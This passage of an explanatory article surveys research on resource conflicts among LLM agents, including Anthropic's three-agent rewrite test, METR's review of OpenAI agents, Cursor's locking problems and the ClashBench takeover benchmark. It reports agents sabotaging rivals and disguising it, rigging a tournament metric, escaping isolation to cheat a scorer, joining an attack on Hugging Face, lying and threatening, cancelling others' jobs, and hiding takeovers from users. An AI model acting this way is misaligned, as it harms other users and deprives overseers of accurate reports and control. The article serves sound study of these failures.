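The researchers then gave the agents random numbers between 0 and 1, with no instructions for using them. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the final round, out of a possible eight:

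| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but usually did when it was higher. When all the agents in a group had the same number, they tended to make the same choice. Seventeen of the 24 Sol groups sent every job to A, while the other seven sent most of their jobs to B and completed only two to four. When the agents had different numbers, choices varied more within each group, but the overall share of agents choosing A barely changed. Using different numbers made little or no difference for two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

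### How a private number works like a convention

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) explains that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm with the same message make the same choice, which is the best possible result when their choices need to match and the worst when they need to differ. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that identical agents with identical information need some randomness to take different roles reliably.

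Private numbers let agents that reason in the same way make different choices, much as arrival order does under the first-to-arrive convention. If all the agents follow the rule "choose B if the number is high", they will often choose differently because their numbers differ.

Unlike a true convention, this rule is not fully self-enforcing. If each of the nine agents independently chooses A 73 percent of the time, about the rate seen in Sol, a request to A succeeds about 87 percent of the time and a request to B about 69 percent. An agent with a high number would therefore gain by ignoring the rule and choosing A. Still, the 69 percent success rate for B is slightly better than the 67 percent every agent gets when they all choose A.

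A scheduler could do better by assigning seven agents to A and two to B. This would fill all eight places, and no agent would gain by switching. Moving from B to A would lower an agent's chance of success from 100 to 75 percent, and moving from A to B would lower it from 86 to 67 percent.

Copies of a model don't always make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves, without communication. Several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result when the players needed to make different choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly did better than the benchmark Nash equilibrium.

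### Silence, aggression and identical reasoning

It is possible to separate the cost of silence from the cost of identical reasoning by comparing assigned roles with independent random choices and with agents that choose alike:

| Situation | Assigned roles | Best independent random choices | Agents choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, one unit | Unit used in every round | Used in 44% of rounds | Never used |
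| Nine jobs, two services | 8 jobs done | 7.40 | 6.00 |
| Fifty drivers, two roads | 60 minutes | 60.8 minutes | 95 minutes |

With two services, the agents lose 0.6 jobs because they cannot assign roles, and another 1.4 because they choose alike. On the roads, being unable to communicate adds less than a minute, while reasoning identically adds about 34 minutes. Being unable to communicate matters far more when three agents want one unit. Unless they learn to take turns, they waste more than half the rounds even with the best random policy.

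Excess demand explains more of the overloads in Mori and Johnson's experiment than similar reasoning does. If three agents sharing one unit make an average of one request per round between them, two or more of them can request it, causing an overload, in at most half the rounds, however similar their reasoning. Overload rates of 70 to 89 percent therefore mean that the agents requested more than the capacity on average. With four agents and two units the limit is 67 percent, which the larger models also exceeded. In the groups that shared a personality prompt, the agents' choices were only weakly correlated from round to round.

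The optimistic agents may have made these excess requests because they thought there was room, rather than out of aggression, since their prompt told them to expect that the bar would not be too crowded. In the energy and queue experiments, the agents used too much and also shared a model or reasoned alike. Neither experiment varied the agents' similarity, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from overuse and how much from similarity.

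Letting agents talk may not prevent overuse. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could send messages and formed social groups, but according to Mori and Johnson, attendance still hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

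## Conflicts between agents in working systems

Agents in an experiment usually know from the start that they are sharing a resource, but an agent on a working computer system may discover a rival only when its own work starts to disappear. Anthropic saw this kind of behaviour among deployed agents and published a test modelled on it in August 2026.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different language. In the runs it quotes, the languages were Rust, TypeScript and Go. The agents had four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed.

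The finished program could be in only one language, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked. The situation resembles Hawk–Dove more than bargaining over shares, because the agents had nothing to divide and a long fight could leave the program unusable for everyone.

Every model soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, using increasingly aggressive methods, and some disguised what they were doing. Their assumption was false at first, since each agent was only following its instructions, but it became true once they acted on it. Stastny and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when they punished partners that were only following a different standard of fairness.

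Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. In the remaining runs, the agents never settled the conflict.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 percent). Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

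The truce figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. An agent that negotiates after winning may get better terms than one that negotiates from the start. Anthropic does not report whose language survived in those runs, so the high truce rate does not show whether striking first helped.

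One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out the other two. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would ruin the program. A quick victory may do less damage than a long fight, but all three agents can reason this way, and then the fastest one wins. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner and are not necessarily better at coordinating.

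Aggression could not have helped the agents on average in this test. All three ran on the same model and only one could win, so each could expect to win at most one run in three. Drawing lots at the start would have given each agent a one-in-three chance of winning without the damage. A more aggressive model might do better against two less aggressive ones, but Anthropic did not mix models within a run.

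### How the fighting stopped

In many runs that ended in a truce, the agents had realized that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

These signals differ in how much they should reassure a rival. A written apology commits the agent to nothing. Removing harmful code gives up an advantage, at least until the agent rebuilds it, and other agents can check that the code is gone. Asking a human to intervene is harder to explain as a trick, because an agent that expects to win by force gains little by inviting someone who can overrule it. But the agents may have sent these signals because they had already decided to stop, so the runs cannot show how much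 the signals achieved.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament instead. Each wrote a version of the program in its own language, and they agreed that the best performer would win. In the run Anthropic describes, the Rust agent looked for a performance measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded.

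The Rust agent's user got everything they asked for, and the other two users got nothing. Those users may have had good reasons for their choices, such as a staff that knows only TypeScript, but the agents settled the matter without asking them. If the organisation needed speed most, the tournament may have produced the best program for the group. A human could have judged whether speed mattered most, but the agents adopted a standard that one of them had chosen to suit itself.

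The tournament did little damage compared with a long fight. It also rewarded agents that appeared to cooperate while steering the group towards a rule that favoured them. This kind of aggression, which the truce statistics don't show, was possible because the losers were willing to concede.

### Holds, vetoes and promises

Agents can also develop rules for sharing while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They used the messages mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also documents how the agents managed the files and tools they shared.

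The agents treated some shared files as having an owner. An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a change that another agent had announced. These rules worked much like Sugden's possession rule, under which the holder insists and the others yield.

In one case, only one agent, which METR calls B, was allowed to change a certain file. The file vanished and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that a third agent had once waited for a time before acting in a similar emergency, so D announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed to hold off making changes itself. The agents had in effect added an exception to the possession rule, so that ownership lapses if the owner stays silent after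 a public warning.

The same procedure could also be an empty formality, because if silence counts as consent, whoever sets the deadline has most of the power. One agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it. It allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, received none, and went ahead.

Some agents ignored the rules. One agent had placed a HOLD on shared work, found that another had overwritten the work anyway, and planned to reverse the change and post a VETO. Another noticed many agents violating a hold but kept respecting it, which put it in the position of a rule-follower among hawks, who gives way and gets nothing in return.

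Agents could also post under each other's names, and one did so by accident. Some then began to sign their messages digitally, which let others check that a message came from the same sender as before. At least 19 agents had sent a total of 429 signed messages by July 13. A signature makes a HOLD or VETO more credible only if recipients check it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

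The agents also held each other to promises. One agent had agreed to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent wrote "please honor commit", arguing that the first had already lost its chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have eventually gone ahead, citing fairness and the value to the group.

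Several agents gave up their own chances in this way, often because they thought the test's scorer would disqualify them anyway for having seen the answer improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so a volunteer may have given up a pass it could have had. The agents that urged it on could benefit from the result without risking their own tasks. Not every agent agreed to such sacrifices. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment withdrew from its own attempt minutes before the end because it decided the risk outweighed the benefit.

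i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so persistent pressure may work on them. The human writing they learn from contains many examples of self-sacrifice. Some training may also reward agents for a group's success. Rubin presents all three as hypotheses.

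Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more inclined to defer to others. Training agents to resist exploitation may cause the opposite problem. After Anthropic introduced such training, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson argues that developers need agents that others cannot exploit but that also avoid needless fights, and that nobody yet knows how to balance the two.

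METR's examples do not establish how often agents kept to the rules. Its staff relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. There is also no similar group without such rules for comparison. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) add in *SCARCE* that accounts reconstructed after an incident cannot show when such arrangements form or what sustains them.

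The OpenAI agents also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Most shared the goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and one agent's success would not have prevented another's. Agents competing for the same computing time would have less reason to respect a HOLD.

### Hoarded locks and cancelled jobs

Agents that share a goal can still hoard resources. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had many agents work on one project as equals. Each agent claimed tasks in a shared file and used a lock to stop others from changing the file at the same time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

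The agents that never released their locks gained nothing by making the others wait, and some had failed while holding a lock. To an observer, an agent in this state looks the same as one that refuses to concede. A time limit on each lock would serve the same purpose as agent D's countdown.

Cursor replaced the locks with a system that rejects an agent's change if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company got better results by having some agents plan and assign tasks while others carried them out without coordinating among themselves. Hundreds of agents could then work on the same code with few conflicts. The division of roles improved results by reducing the need to bargain, without changing how cooperative the agents were.

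Agents have also stopped jobs that belonged to other users. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report Anthropic released with the model in April 2026, describes a researcher who asked an early version to stop one evaluation running on a server. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic classes this as recklessness. The agent was not competing with those users, and the researcher did not need their jobs stopped.

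A case listed by the AI Incident Database comes closer to taking a resource from a rival. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from the waitlist, which would have moved anyone behind that member up a place.

The public learns of such cases only if somebody notices and reports them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably depends more on which companies publish details than on which companies' agents misbehave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

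The catalogue also covers a different kind of misconduct from the one discussed here. An agent that cancels a stranger's job may be doing what its own user wants, in which case it would fall outside METR's definition. Incident reports rarely include what the agent's user gained, what the other side lost, or what would have happened if the agent had waited. Cases in which an agent waits its turn rarely become incidents, so a count of incidents cannot show whether waiting works better than taking resources.

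### A controlled test of takeovers

To measure how often agents take over resources, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, staged 268 conflicts and tested 17 models through three coding tools. In each case, one task was already running and using a resource when the agent received a second task that needed the same resource. The agent had enough access to stop the first task, but nobody had told it that it could. The table shows results without any extra instructions:

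| What the tasks competed for | Agent deliberately interfered | Agent's task succeeded and the other failed |
|---|---|---|
| Something only one can use, such as a meeting room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| A shared setting or file that either can overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| A limited quota, such as disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Capacity that slows down when shared, such as processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |
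| All conflicts | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Agents interfered least when the two tasks could run at the same time, even if slowly, and most when only one could have the resource. Attempts to take a resource did not always succeed. In contests over something only one task could use, agents interfered far more often than they both finished their own task and broke the other. In conflicts over locks, they finished their own task and broke the other slightly more often than they interfered, because an agent can also break another task by accident.

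Most agents that interfered knew about the conflict. Agents explicitly recognised it in 64.7 percent of runs and interfered in 68.5 percent of those. Of the agents that told their users about the conflict, 65.6 percent interfered before getting an answer, and only 19.4 percent stopped and left the decision to the user.

In 31.9 percent of the deliberate, successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. In one run, an agent needed a room for a client meeting, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it, and told its user only that the booking was complete. If neither user knows what happened, nobody can apologise, retaliate or choose a different agent next time.

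The test favours aggression in one respect, because the task already running could not retaliate or keep a record of the agent. The test also does not compare the agent's success rate when it interfered with its success rate when it held back. An aggressive agent clearly beat its rival in 44.5 percent of runs, but in some of those runs it might have finished its own task without harming the other. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and do not offer its rates as estimates of how often such takeovers happen in real use.

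Xie and colleagues also tested how instructions changed the agents' behaviour. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2 percent. Permitting them to stop other processes raised it by about the same amount. The researchers therefore recommend limits on what agents can affect, including quotas, separate workspaces and tools that check who owns a task.
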